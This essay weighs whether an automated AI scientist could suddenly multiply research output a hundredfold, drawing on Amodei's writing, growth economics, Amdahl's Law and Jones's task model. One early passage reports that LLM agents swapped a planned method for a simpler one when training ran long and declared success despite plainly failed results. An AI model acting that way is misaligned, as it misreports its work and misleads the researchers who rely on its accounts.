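# Whether an Automatic Scientist Could Suddenly Multiply Research Output a Hundredfold, and What Would Limit It

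## The forecast and the premises it rests on

An automatic discoverer is an AI system that can do the intellectual work of research by itself, from choosing questions and forming hypotheses to designing tests and interpreting the results. Nobody has built one yet, though as of late 2026 AI systems do large parts of that work in some fields. People who expect one disagree widely about how much it would speed up science. One forecast is that research output would not suddenly rise a hundredfold, because ideas would still need testing by physical experiment and the world's capacity for experiments grows slowly. This forecast covers the pace of science after such a system arrives and does not predict when that will happen.

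### The stages of research, and who does them in 2026

Research on an empirical question has about six stages. A researcher picks a question, proposes a hypothesis that would answer it, designs an experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong, runs the experiment, analyses the data, and shows the result to other scientists, who look for mistakes and sometimes repeat the work. Few projects go straight through these stages, because researchers return to the hypothesis or even the question after a bad result. Most of this work is reading, reasoning and writing, which software can in principle do alone, but running or repeating an experiment takes hands or instruments.

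AI has progressed furthest in research where the experiment is a computer program. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a chain of language-model agents (programs in which a text-generating model plans its own steps and uses tools such as a code editor) produce a machine-learning paper from first idea to finished manuscript. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper on why one method of detecting jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, does not work. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra put the AI share of the work on this paper at 95 per cent or more for experimental design, for execution and analysis, and for writing. They put it at between 50 and 95 per cent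 for forming the hypothesis, because people had marked out the area to search.

Those are the pair's own ratings of their one success, and a human decision ended most of the failed experiments. But the agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones are stronger. When a training run took too long, the coding agent would treat the delay as an error and swap the planned method for a simpler one. Agents also declared success when the results had plainly failed.

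Progress is more uneven in laboratory science. Fortune (2026) reported in February that leading biology laboratories were using agents built on Anthropic's AI model Claude to analyse and annotate data and to coordinate work, tasks that can make a project take years. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, surveys more ambitious systems. Robin searches the biological literature, proposes experiments and interprets the resulting data, but it cannot carry out the experiments fully automatically. A-Lab uses robots to make inorganic materials, but it can do only what its equipment allows. King grades all such systems from 0 to 5 by how much people still intervene. At level 3, a machine chooses, runs and analyses experiments in a loop, within a question and a range of actions that people set beforehand. At level 5, it finds important problems, invents methods and runs whole research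 programmes unaided. King judges that no existing system matches the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, and that today's systems rarely invent new experimental techniques.

Choosing the question is the part of scientific thinking that people have delegated least to machines. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) review well-known successes, including a drug candidate for an eye disease and millions of candidate crystal structures, and find that in each case people specified the problem, supplied the data and set the criterion of success. They doubt that larger models alone will change this, because models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed attempts and much of the unwritten craft of the laboratory. They also cite a study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which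 scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63 per cent. If Bisht and colleagues are right, the automatic discoverer is further off than its promoters think, but the forecast assumes that it has arrived and concerns only what happens next.

Attempts to automate science date back to at least the 1960s. At Stanford in the 1960s and 1970s, a program called DENDRAL inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. Later, BACON rediscovered known scientific laws by searching tables of numbers for constant ratios and products. Both worked on data that people had already collected. In 1990 Jan Żytkow and colleagues put an AI program in direct control of laboratory equipment, by King's account for the first time. In the 2000s King's own group built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast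 genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for possible drugs and became a model for the self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. Adam and Eve each worked in one narrow domain. Since 2023, language models have made such systems somewhat broader. Coscientist designed and performed chemistry tasks in 2023, and The AI Scientist went from idea to manuscript in machine learning in 2024.

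### The argument

The forecast has four premises.

1. A finding counts only once somebody has validated it, that is, found out whether it is true.
2. In most sciences validation needs physical experiments, and these scale slowly.
3. Fast thinking cannot make up for slow testing.
4. The automatic discoverer cannot quickly remove this limit or find a way round it.

If all the premises hold, research output will not suddenly jump a hundredfold, however clever the automatic scientist is. Anyone who expects such a jump has to reject at least one premise. The premises are compatible with a large speed-up, even a tenfold one, and with a hundredfold rise over decades.

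Counting only validated findings excludes growth that comes merely from producing more papers. Language models can write hypotheses, and now whole manuscripts, in any quantity someone will pay for, so the number of papers could rise a hundredfold without anyone knowing more about nature. King warns of machine-made hypotheses that sound plausible but have no experimental support. The premise that only validated findings count is close to a definition, and one can accept it and still expect a sudden hundredfold increase.

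The claim that physical experiments scale slowly in most sciences needs more support. It says "most" because there are exceptions such as mathematics, where, as Bisht and colleagues note, a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs mechanically) either verifies a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. For a new material, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, while an attempt to make the material can take months and ends in a measurement that itself needs interpreting. "Scale slowly" can also mean either that each experiment takes a long time or that laboratories cannot soon run many more of them. A thousand mouse studies run in parallel take no longer than one if there are enough mice and technicians, so researchers in a field where each question takes a long time to answer can still answer many at once, given the money.

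Whether thinking can make up for testing depends on the project. Suppose a project needs a year of thought and then a year of waiting for mice to age. Instantaneous thought would cut it from two years to one, but no further gain in intelligence would shorten it. However, a researcher who can tell which of ten experiments is decisive can skip the other nine and use fewer mice, so thought then replaces some of the testing. The premise is right that some waiting is unavoidable, but it is overstated if it means that the amount of waiting never changes.

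The remaining claim is that the discoverer has no quick way round the limit. I expect most of the disagreement here to be about how long a way round would take.

An automatic discoverer could work on the bottleneck itself by designing faster instruments, better simulations or laboratory robots. Today's systems rarely do this, but that is weak evidence about what a system assumed to match the best scientists could do. Building and testing the new equipment would still take time.

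### Amodei's essay of 2024

It is unclear who first put these premises together. Dario Amodei came close to the conclusion in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, although he expects AI to transform medicine. He worked in biology and neuroscience before becoming chief executive of Anthropic, a position that gives him a commercial interest in making large promises. His essay is the fullest treatment of the question by someone who expects large gains.

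Amodei starts from what he calls powerful AI, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people which experiments to run. Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little because data or social factors limit the pace of progress. He attributes the second view to the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias, though he doubts that either fully holds it.

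To find a middle ground, Amodei borrows an idea from economics, the marginal return to labour, which is what one more worker adds while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. He applies the idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take time to grow, and experiments often have to follow one another, so curing cancer may take some minimum amount of time. The second is missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is chaos, since in some systems even a huge increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly. The fourth is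 the limits people impose through laws, clinical trial rules and habit, and the fifth is the laws of physics. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that, on a panel with the chief executive of Pfizer, he reduced the list to two main hurdles, the physical world and human bureaucracy.

Up to this point, Amodei's argument is nearly the same as the forecast's, but he differs on what happens over time. He thinks that these limits are severe at first and that intelligence then increasingly works around them, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. By the same reasoning, he expects AI to build better AI, but expects this to matter less for science than one might imagine, because the other limits would remain.

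He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Examples include CRISPR gene editing and cheap genome sequencing. He thinks powerful AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Many come from small projects that nobody thought promising. Most do not depend on one another, so researchers can work on them in parallel. Many could also have come much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could serve as a general gene editor.

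The CRISPR story is good evidence that a missing idea can hold back research, but it describes a success. To know how often ideas are the limit, Amodei would also need to count the equally attractive ideas that failed in the lab, and he does not. He calls the tenfold figure a guess.

He uses it to derive his main prediction, 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that clinical trials, which seem the obvious obstacle, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a huge trial. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked well and won approval in nine months, and he allows about a year from start to finish for a drug of that kind. His list of hopes also includes a doubling of the human lifespan, which fits the forecast less easily because, as he notes in a footnote, nobody might know within the period whether it had worked. Under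 the rule that only validated findings count, such a treatment would add nothing to output until people had lived long enough to show that it worked.

Amodei is very sceptical of a hundredfold speedup, or 100 years of progress in one year. He argues that too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments. Each experiment has a latency, the time it takes to produce a result, and some number of rounds is unavoidable. He is nevertheless open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, though he admits this may sound absurd.

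A thousand years of progress in ten years is an average of 100 years of progress per year, and in five years it is 200. Both statements can be true only if the delay comes first and most of the results come later, when a vast number of parallel projects finish their early rounds. If the first two years of ten brought almost nothing, the other eight would have to average about 125 years' worth each. The hundredfold rate would then arrive a few years late, possibly quite abruptly. Amodei's scepticism therefore supports the forecast for the first year or so of powerful AI, but much less after that. His central guess is still the tenfold one.

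Amodei has not withdrawn any of this. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) refers back to the essay's hopes for biology without revising them. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) goes somewhat further on ways around the limit, suggesting that AI simulation or analysis may soon replace many slow steps in drug testing, such as toxicity tests on several animal species. There he worries about regulation. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, and he expects a surge of new candidates to overwhelm it unless the agencies reform.

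His public statements since then have been similarly ambitious. In August he conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises", according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reports that in September he again predicted cures for most diseases in five to ten years. In a video for investors, released on 10 November ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as quoted in Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. This timeline is no bolder than his 2024 estimate of seven to twelve years if AI came quickly, but the wording is bolder, since the essay expected some rare cancers to persist. Later that month he spoke of a century of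 progress in a decade, but added that there were only early results so far and that experiments and trials "will still take time", according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*.

Some people, including Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, think even the tenfold figure is far too high. According to NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?*, he dismissed such predictions and said that none of the roughly 50 AI companies his firm had evaluated had independently produced a working drug. Others think Amodei is far too cautious. They expect experiments to hardly limit research at all, because AI would surpass the best human scientists and, with enormously more energy and computing power, could calculate much of what laboratories now have to measure.

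## What a hundredfold jump in output would mean

A hundredfold rise in research output could refer to papers, validated findings, or progress towards something people want, such as longer lives or denser computer chips. These have grown at such different rates over the past century that a forecast about one is a poor guide to the others.

### Papers, findings and progress

The number of papers published each year has already risen more than a hundredfold. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor put the increase between 1900 and 2015 at 500-fold, a doubling roughly every 12 years. Most of the measures of progress they collected are flat or falling. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier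 ones, despite the vast growth in money and people. Matt Clancy found that about 90 per cent of the papers behind the 1970 prizes were less than 20 years old, compared with only 50 per cent for the 2015 prizes.

Each of these measures has flaws. Nobel Prizes could be going to older discoveries because committees take longer to recognise good work. Another measure uses citations to identify papers that displace earlier research, but it misses AlphaFold, the AI program that predicts protein shapes. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge these flaws. They are confident that progress has slowed relative to the people and money going in, but less sure whether it has slowed in absolute terms.

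Publishing more papers also does not guarantee more validated findings. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, errors in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before today's language models, and more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID with AI produced no clinically useful tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that extra papers may even slow progress. Scientists can read only so much, so too many papers push them towards work that is already famous, and AI would add more. One reader objected that this describes the language models of July 2025, while people who promise a century of progress in a decade mean very different future systems. The objection is fair, because an automatic discoverer could read everything, so human attention would limit it much less.

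### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares research effort with progress, one field at a time. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a result divided by the number of researchers working on it, and estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a regularity known as Moore's Law, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The factor ranges from 8 to 352, depending on whose spending the paper counts.

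Other fields show the same pattern. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined. American life expectancy has risen by a steady 1.8 years a decade since 1950. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. That figure had been rising until the mid-1980s.

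These results are about growth rates. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, a rise of roughly three-million-fold for an 18-fold rise in effort. Judged by transistor count alone, researchers would appear to have become vastly more productive. Bloom and colleagues instead treat each doubling as the same amount of progress, and concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why exponential growth should be the benchmark.

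By the same measure, a hundredfold jump in progress would mean transistor counts doubling every week and life expectancy rising by 18 years every year. A hundredfold rise in validated findings is a much weaker claim, since most findings change these figures very little.

Some economists dispute that ideas have become scarcer. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that research has drawn in less able people as it has expanded. They estimate from data on earnings and job changes that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. That would explain roughly a twofold fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues find an eightfold fall across the whole economy between the 1960s and the 2000s, so most of the decline would remain unexplained.

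*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct challenge, using the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input have been rising, but firms' growth has fallen after accounting for the growth in their patents. On this account, firms find ideas as easily as ever but get less growth out of them. However, a patent is a legal claim, and a firm can file more of them without learning more. I think the study is better evidence that the link between ideas and growth has weakened than that science is as productive as it used to be.

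*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas get harder to find but adds that people also get better at finding them, and that growth has sped up over the long run.

The economist Noah Smith argues in a 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion, that AI might change the balance by ending the shortage of researchers. The supply of talented people is limited, and each needs decades of training to reach the edge of a field. If an AI agent can do research on its own, anyone can add researchers by building chips and data centres, and each new researcher can absorb the literature almost at once. Smith expects an amazing few decades for science, though he says that diminishing returns may eventually set in and that some essential task may still need people.

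The model that Bloom and colleagues use gives a rough idea of what that supply of researchers could do:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further growth gets harder as technology advances. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the American economy. Suppose S rose a hundredfold overnight and stayed there, in an economy whose productivity had been growing at 1.5 per cent a year. Growth would also rise a hundredfold at first. With β at 3.4, it would fall to about a sixth of that peak within a year and return to 1.5 per cent after about 20 years. By then, technology would be nearly four times as productive.

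That would be an enormous gain, but the hundredfold rate of progress would end almost as soon as it began. The calculation also favors Smith's case, because the model lumps minds and laboratories together as research effort and so assumes that a hundred times as many minds come with a hundred times as much equipment.

### What AI has done to the paper count so far

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But scientists' engagement with one another's work fell by 22 per cent, as AI-assisted research concentrated in areas with plenty of data. The scientists chose whether to use AI, so those who did may have been more productive anyway. The papers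 span four decades, so most of the AI used in them is older than language models.

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for a speed-up across whole fields since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. He used 20 years of records from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before journals publish them, and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The number of papers in the site's artificial intelligence category more than quadrupled in recent years, but elsewhere he found only a slight and recent acceleration. Researchers who were already posting before 2020 now have their names on more papers each year. That increase mostly disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, because teams had grown larger.

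The papers do not seem to contain more results either. Brand counted figures, tables and theorems and found no clear rise in any of them. He then had a language model review 4,800 proofs, reasoning that if mathematicians were checking their work with AI, the proofs would contain fewer errors that AI can catch. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than before, and some of the extra errors were simple algebra mistakes.

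Brand's evidence is a useful check on claims that science has already sped up. It is weaker evidence about the future, because it runs only to about 2025 and covers people using AI as a tool. It would also miss work inside companies and long, unfinished projects. Brand is optimistic about AI in science, and his list of likely reasons for the flat figures includes limited human attention, the cost of the best models and the need to test things in the physical world.

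### How fast counts as sudden

A jump here means that yearly output rises far above its earlier trend within a year or two. A hundredfold rise is 6.6 doublings, so the time it takes depends on the length of each doubling.

| Growth in yearly output | Time to a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent a year | 94 years |
| Doubling every 12 years, as papers have done | 80 years |
| Doubling every year | 6.6 years |
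| Doubling every four months | 2.2 years |
| Doubling every 55 days | 1 year |

The forecast would still be right if research output doubled every year, even though that pace would transform any science. It would be wrong only if output doubled about every four months or faster until it had grown a hundredfold, which takes nearly seven doublings.

The speed-up that Amodei doubts, "a hundred years of progress in one year", could require very different increases in output, depending on which century is meant. If output has been growing at 5 per cent a year, the past century produced about 20 times as much as this year will. On the same trend, the next century would produce about 2,600 times as much as this year. The phrase means a hundredfold increase only if every year of the century is counted as equal to this one.

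The forecast is also about research as a whole, and a single kind of result can jump much further. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman quotes Demis Hassabis describing AlphaFold, for which he shared a Nobel Prize, as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". If every predicted protein shape counted as one finding, the hundredfold jump would already have happened. Most people would reject that count, because a prediction still needs checking and one protein shape matters less than the result of a large drug trial. Findings need to be weighted by importance before they are added up, and there is no agreed way to do that. In practice, a hundredfold jump in research as a whole would have to show up in many fields at once.

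### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) searches history for abrupt technological progress. It measures each jump by how many years earlier it came than the previous rate of progress would predict. Suppose a machine scored 600 five years ago, had been improving by 2 points a year, and now scores 800. The 200-point gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress.

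The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them equal to more than a century. Many of these came from patchy records, and only ten events produced a jump of over a century that clearly broke with the past. The best explosives before 1945 were about twice as powerful as TNT by weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump of some 7,000 years. Particle accelerator energy, chess program ratings and American syphilis deaths after the arrival of penicillin showed no jump of even ten years.

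*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found clear jumps of more than a century's worth of progress only about once per thousand years of each trend. These jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress. Both figures are closer to an upper limit than an average, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

A jump can be worth many years of progress without being a large multiple. In 1987 a new material raised the highest known temperature for superconduction (electricity flowing without resistance) from somewhere above 30 kelvin to over 90. That was less than a tripling, but it counts as 140 years of progress because earlier progress had been so slow. The steamship Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any ship before it, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best liner. Research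 output has grown much faster than most of these trends did, so a jump of the same multiple would be worth fewer years. If output had been growing at 5 per cent a year, an overnight hundredfold rise would be worth only 94 years, just short of what AI Impacts calls a large discontinuity. It would still be a larger multiple than most of the ten great jumps.

Jumps were also much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in broader measures. Grace counts 4.6 jumps per trend for such features and 0.7 for everything else. Total research output is a broad measure, and its nearest historical parallel may be the total output of books. After the printing press arrived, western Europe's book production doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Even at that pace, a hundredfold rise would take almost three centuries.

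The first flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can produce a sudden result. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they did not affect the record time for crossing the ocean until one could fly the whole way, in 1919. Sixteen years of improvement then showed up in the record all at once. Similarly, AI systems might get better at individual stages of research for years with little effect on total output, because people still have to do the rest. Output might then leap when a system can do every stage.

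I think this is the best historical argument for expecting a jump, but the parallel is incomplete because aeroplanes didn't need ships, while an automatic scientist would at first depend on the same laboratories as everyone else.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in growth rate. Of 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, even a small jump in research output would be a reason to expect faster growth afterwards, and years of such growth could multiply output a hundredfold without any single year standing out.

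### Three factors that multiply to a hundred

For research that depends on experiments, the output of validated findings is the product of three quantities:

validated findings per year = experimental capacity × experiments per unit of capacity × findings per experiment

Experimental capacity is the number of places and machines that can run experiments, such as laboratory benches, telescopes and hospitals that take part in trials. Experiments per unit of capacity is the number of experiments each one completes in a year. Findings per experiment is the average number of validated findings each experiment produces.

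An imaginary field has 1,000 laboratory benches, each completing 50 experiments a year. One experiment in ten yields a validated finding, so the field produces 5,000 findings a year. With five times as many benches, five times as many experiments per bench, and a yield of four in ten, it would produce 500,000 findings a year, a hundred times as many (5 × 5 × 4 = 100).

Output could rise a hundredfold without any single factor rising that much, because the three factors multiply. If they rose equally, each would need to rise only about 4.6-fold. It would be hard to build a hundred times as many laboratories in two years, but that difficulty doesn't rule out a hundredfold jump in output.

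The equation is true by definition, but the factors may not be able to rise together. Additional experiments may be less productive if scientists have already done the most promising ones. In cancer research, Bloom and colleagues report that publications of clinical trials rose 14-fold between 1975 and 2006, while the years of life saved per trial fell by a factor of nearly five. The number of findings per experiment may also have a limit. In a field where half of all experiments already yield a finding, that number can quadruple only if single experiments start to answer several questions.

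The factors would also have to rise within the same year or two for output to jump. Better software can improve the choice of experiments in weeks, but new buildings and trained technicians take years. If capacity only doubled in two years, the other two factors would have to supply the remaining fiftyfold increase. For instance, each experiment could be ten times as informative, and each laboratory could run five times as many experiments.

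## One slow stage and the speed of the whole

The forecast assumes that fast thinking cannot make up for slow testing. How far this is true depends on how the speed of each part of a project affects the speed of the whole. Computer engineers have had a formula for this since 1967, when Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors do little to speed up a program if part of it has to run one step at a time.

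### Amdahl's Law

Suppose that a share p of a project's time goes on work that becomes s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on designing computer hardware with AI, gives the example of a project in which engineers spend 20 per cent of the time writing the design. If AI makes the writing 20 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.235 times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the project would be only 1.25 times faster, because the other 80 per cent of the work would remain.

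If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by at most 1/(1 − p), however large s is. A hundredfold speed-up therefore needs at least 99 per cent of the work to become faster, and if exactly 99 per cent does, that work would have to take no time at all. A four-year project would have to finish in about two weeks, including every step that AI could not speed up, such as growing cells or waiting for a delivery.

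*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), a questionnaire for biomedical researchers, suggests that the most capable AI might speed up cognitive tasks, such as interpreting results, by at most about 100 times and physical tasks by about 25 times. For a project that now divides its time equally between the two, Amdahl's Law gives an overall speed-up of 40 times. The total could reach 100 only in a project with no physical tasks. The questionnaire presents these figures as estimates for researchers to comment on, and also asks what might keep real projects below them.

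Amdahl's Law is sound arithmetic, but it may not fit research. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that the formula assumes a fixed division between work that extra processors can share and work that they cannot, which no longer describes computers well. Research does not fit the formula perfectly either, because a laboratory can run several projects at once and use the money it saves on thinking to buy more testing equipment.

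### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has built a model in which laboratories can move their money in this way. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks and asks how much progress a laboratory can buy with a fixed budget. Leaving out a term for how past progress affects future progress, his production function is:

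rate of progress = constant × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is how much of a task the laboratory completes, and θ is the complementarity between tasks, or how poorly a fast task makes up for a slow one. The formula is a type of average, and the type depends on θ. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and the output of one rises to 100.

| θ | Type of average | Average of 1 and 100 | Limit if the 100 keeps growing |
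|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | None |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | None |
| −1/2 | Between geometric and harmonic | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minus infinity | The smaller number | 1 | 1 |

Jones assumes that θ is below zero in research. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) compared research to a thousand-part rocket that will not fly without its engine, however good the other parts are. When θ is −1, the model combines task speeds exactly as Amdahl's Law does.

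In the model, people can do every task, but machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do only some. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more per dollar than a person would. AI can speed up research by getting better at tasks that machines already do or by taking over tasks from people.

Jones first calculates that if every machine became 1 per cent more productive, progress would speed up by 1 per cent times the machines' share of research spending. He takes that share to be a third, because official statistics put labour's at about two-thirds. Each further improvement adds less, because the machines' tasks become cheaper and take up a shrinking part of the budget. With θ at −1, infinitely productive machines would make progress only 2.25 times as fast.

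Even that is generous, because much of the third goes on buildings, materials and instruments that better software would not improve. If AI takes over only half of the tasks machines do now and becomes infinitely good at them, progress becomes 1.44 times as fast.

Automation without better machines also has a limited effect. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks and account for a third of the spending. If they took over the other half and were as good at the new tasks as at the old ones, progress would again become 2.25 times as fast. If they did the work no more cheaply than people, automating more tasks would add nothing.

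Large speedups come when machines become both better and more widely used. If AI took over 90 per cent of the tasks that people do now, and all machines became infinitely productive, progress could speed up by as much as 225 times for the same spending. If AI took over only 25 per cent of those tasks, the limit would be 4 times.

Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold. With θ at −1, AI would have to take over about half of all human research tasks to reach that speed, however intelligent it was. He argues that if more than half of those tasks have to be done outside a computer, Amodei's millions of fast geniuses will not bring a tenfold speed-up.

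The same formula gives the conditions for a hundredfold increase. AI would have to take over at least 85 per cent of human tasks. If it took over 90 per cent, machines of every type would also have to become about 360 times as productive, and if it took over all of them, about 44 times. An automatic scientist might do all the intellectual tasks as soon as it arrived, but people or machines would still have to do the physical work, such as handling mice and glassware.

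Jones thinks speed-ups of 1.2 or 1.5 times are much more feasible, and he does not consider them disappointing. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. All his multiples describe the initial effect of better AI, which would fade if ideas got harder to find.

He also points out that several bottlenecks can limit the same outcome. A cure for heart disease would lengthen life only modestly if cancer and dementia remained, so even very fast progress in some fields might add little to overall health. This limit applies to progress in health or income. A count of validated findings would be less sensitive to the slowest field, because findings add up across fields.

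### What happens to the money saved

Most of the gap between 225 and the figure from Amdahl's Law comes from reallocating money. When θ is −1, the model gives a simple rule for this, though Jones does not state it in quite this form.

In a simple model, each task adds a delay to every unit of progress, and doubling the spending on a task halves its delay. A laboratory divides its budget best when each task's share of the total delay equals its share of the spending, because then no dollar would save more time on another task.

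Let u be the share of spending that goes to tasks AI leaves untouched, and suppose all the other tasks become instant and free. Only a fraction u of the delay remains, so output rises by a factor of 1/u. The laboratory can also now spend its entire budget on the untouched tasks. This multiplies spending on them by 1/u, which shortens the remaining delay by another factor of 1/u.

ceiling if the money stays where it was = 1/u

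ceiling if the laboratory moves the money = 1/u × 1/u = 1/u²

A hundredfold gain therefore requires u to be at most 10 per cent if the money can be moved and at most 1 per cent if it cannot. The 1 per cent limit is the same as in Amdahl's Law.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Untouched share of spending (u) | Ceiling if money moves | Ceiling if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of present machine tasks | 83% | 1.44 | 1.2 |
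| All present machine tasks | 67% | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 6.7% | 225 | 15 |
| Half of machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 23% | 18 | 4.3 |
| Half of machine tasks and all human tasks | 17% | 36 | 6 |

The first four figures in the "money moves" column are Jones's, and the rest follow from the rule. The 225 is correct only if telescopes, centrifuges and laboratory buildings become infinitely productive along with the software. If physical equipment stays as it is and accounts for a sixth of the original spending, the 225 falls to about 18, or 4.3 if the money cannot move. Even if AI and robots took over every human task, the equipment would limit the speed-up to 36 times.

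The one-sixth share is only an illustration, and the true share varies between fields. Jones expects an extremely intelligent AI to speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, where nearly all the work is thinking, but to do much less for drug development or particle physics.

The 1/u² ceiling depends on the assumption that twice as much money buys twice as much testing. Jones takes prices as fixed, which he thinks is a reasonable starting point because research and development make up only about 3 per cent of the economy. The assumption is reasonable for a single laboratory, but if every laboratory tried to spend its salary budget on electron microscopes in the same year, manufacturers could not keep up and prices would rise. A jump has to happen within a year or two, so 1/u is the better guide to whether one is possible. The higher ceiling becomes more relevant as factories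 expand and new laboratories open.

More money can relieve a bottleneck caused by cost, but not one caused by calendar time, such as waiting for mice to age. A stage's share of spending can also understate how much it delays a project. Keeping a few cages of ageing mice costs little compared with employing a team of scientists, so the mice might account for 2 per cent of a project's budget but half of its duration. The ceiling on the project's speedup would then be twofold, though calculating it from spending would give fiftyfold, even if no money moved between stages.

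### How strong the bottlenecks are

These ceilings depend heavily on θ. If equipment keeps a sixth of spending and people keep a tenth of their tasks, the ceiling with money moved is 18 when θ is −1, 79 when θ is −1/2, and about 9 when θ is −2. If θ were zero or higher, there would be no ceiling.

The main evidence that θ is about −1 comes from Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), who gave each scientist and inventor an index based on citations and tested how well the indices of a team's members predicted the success of their joint work. The less-cited members mattered more than the highly cited ones, and the best prediction was typically close to the harmonic average of the members' indices. According to Jones, separate estimates for hundreds of fields put θ below zero in every field and at about −1 in the median field.

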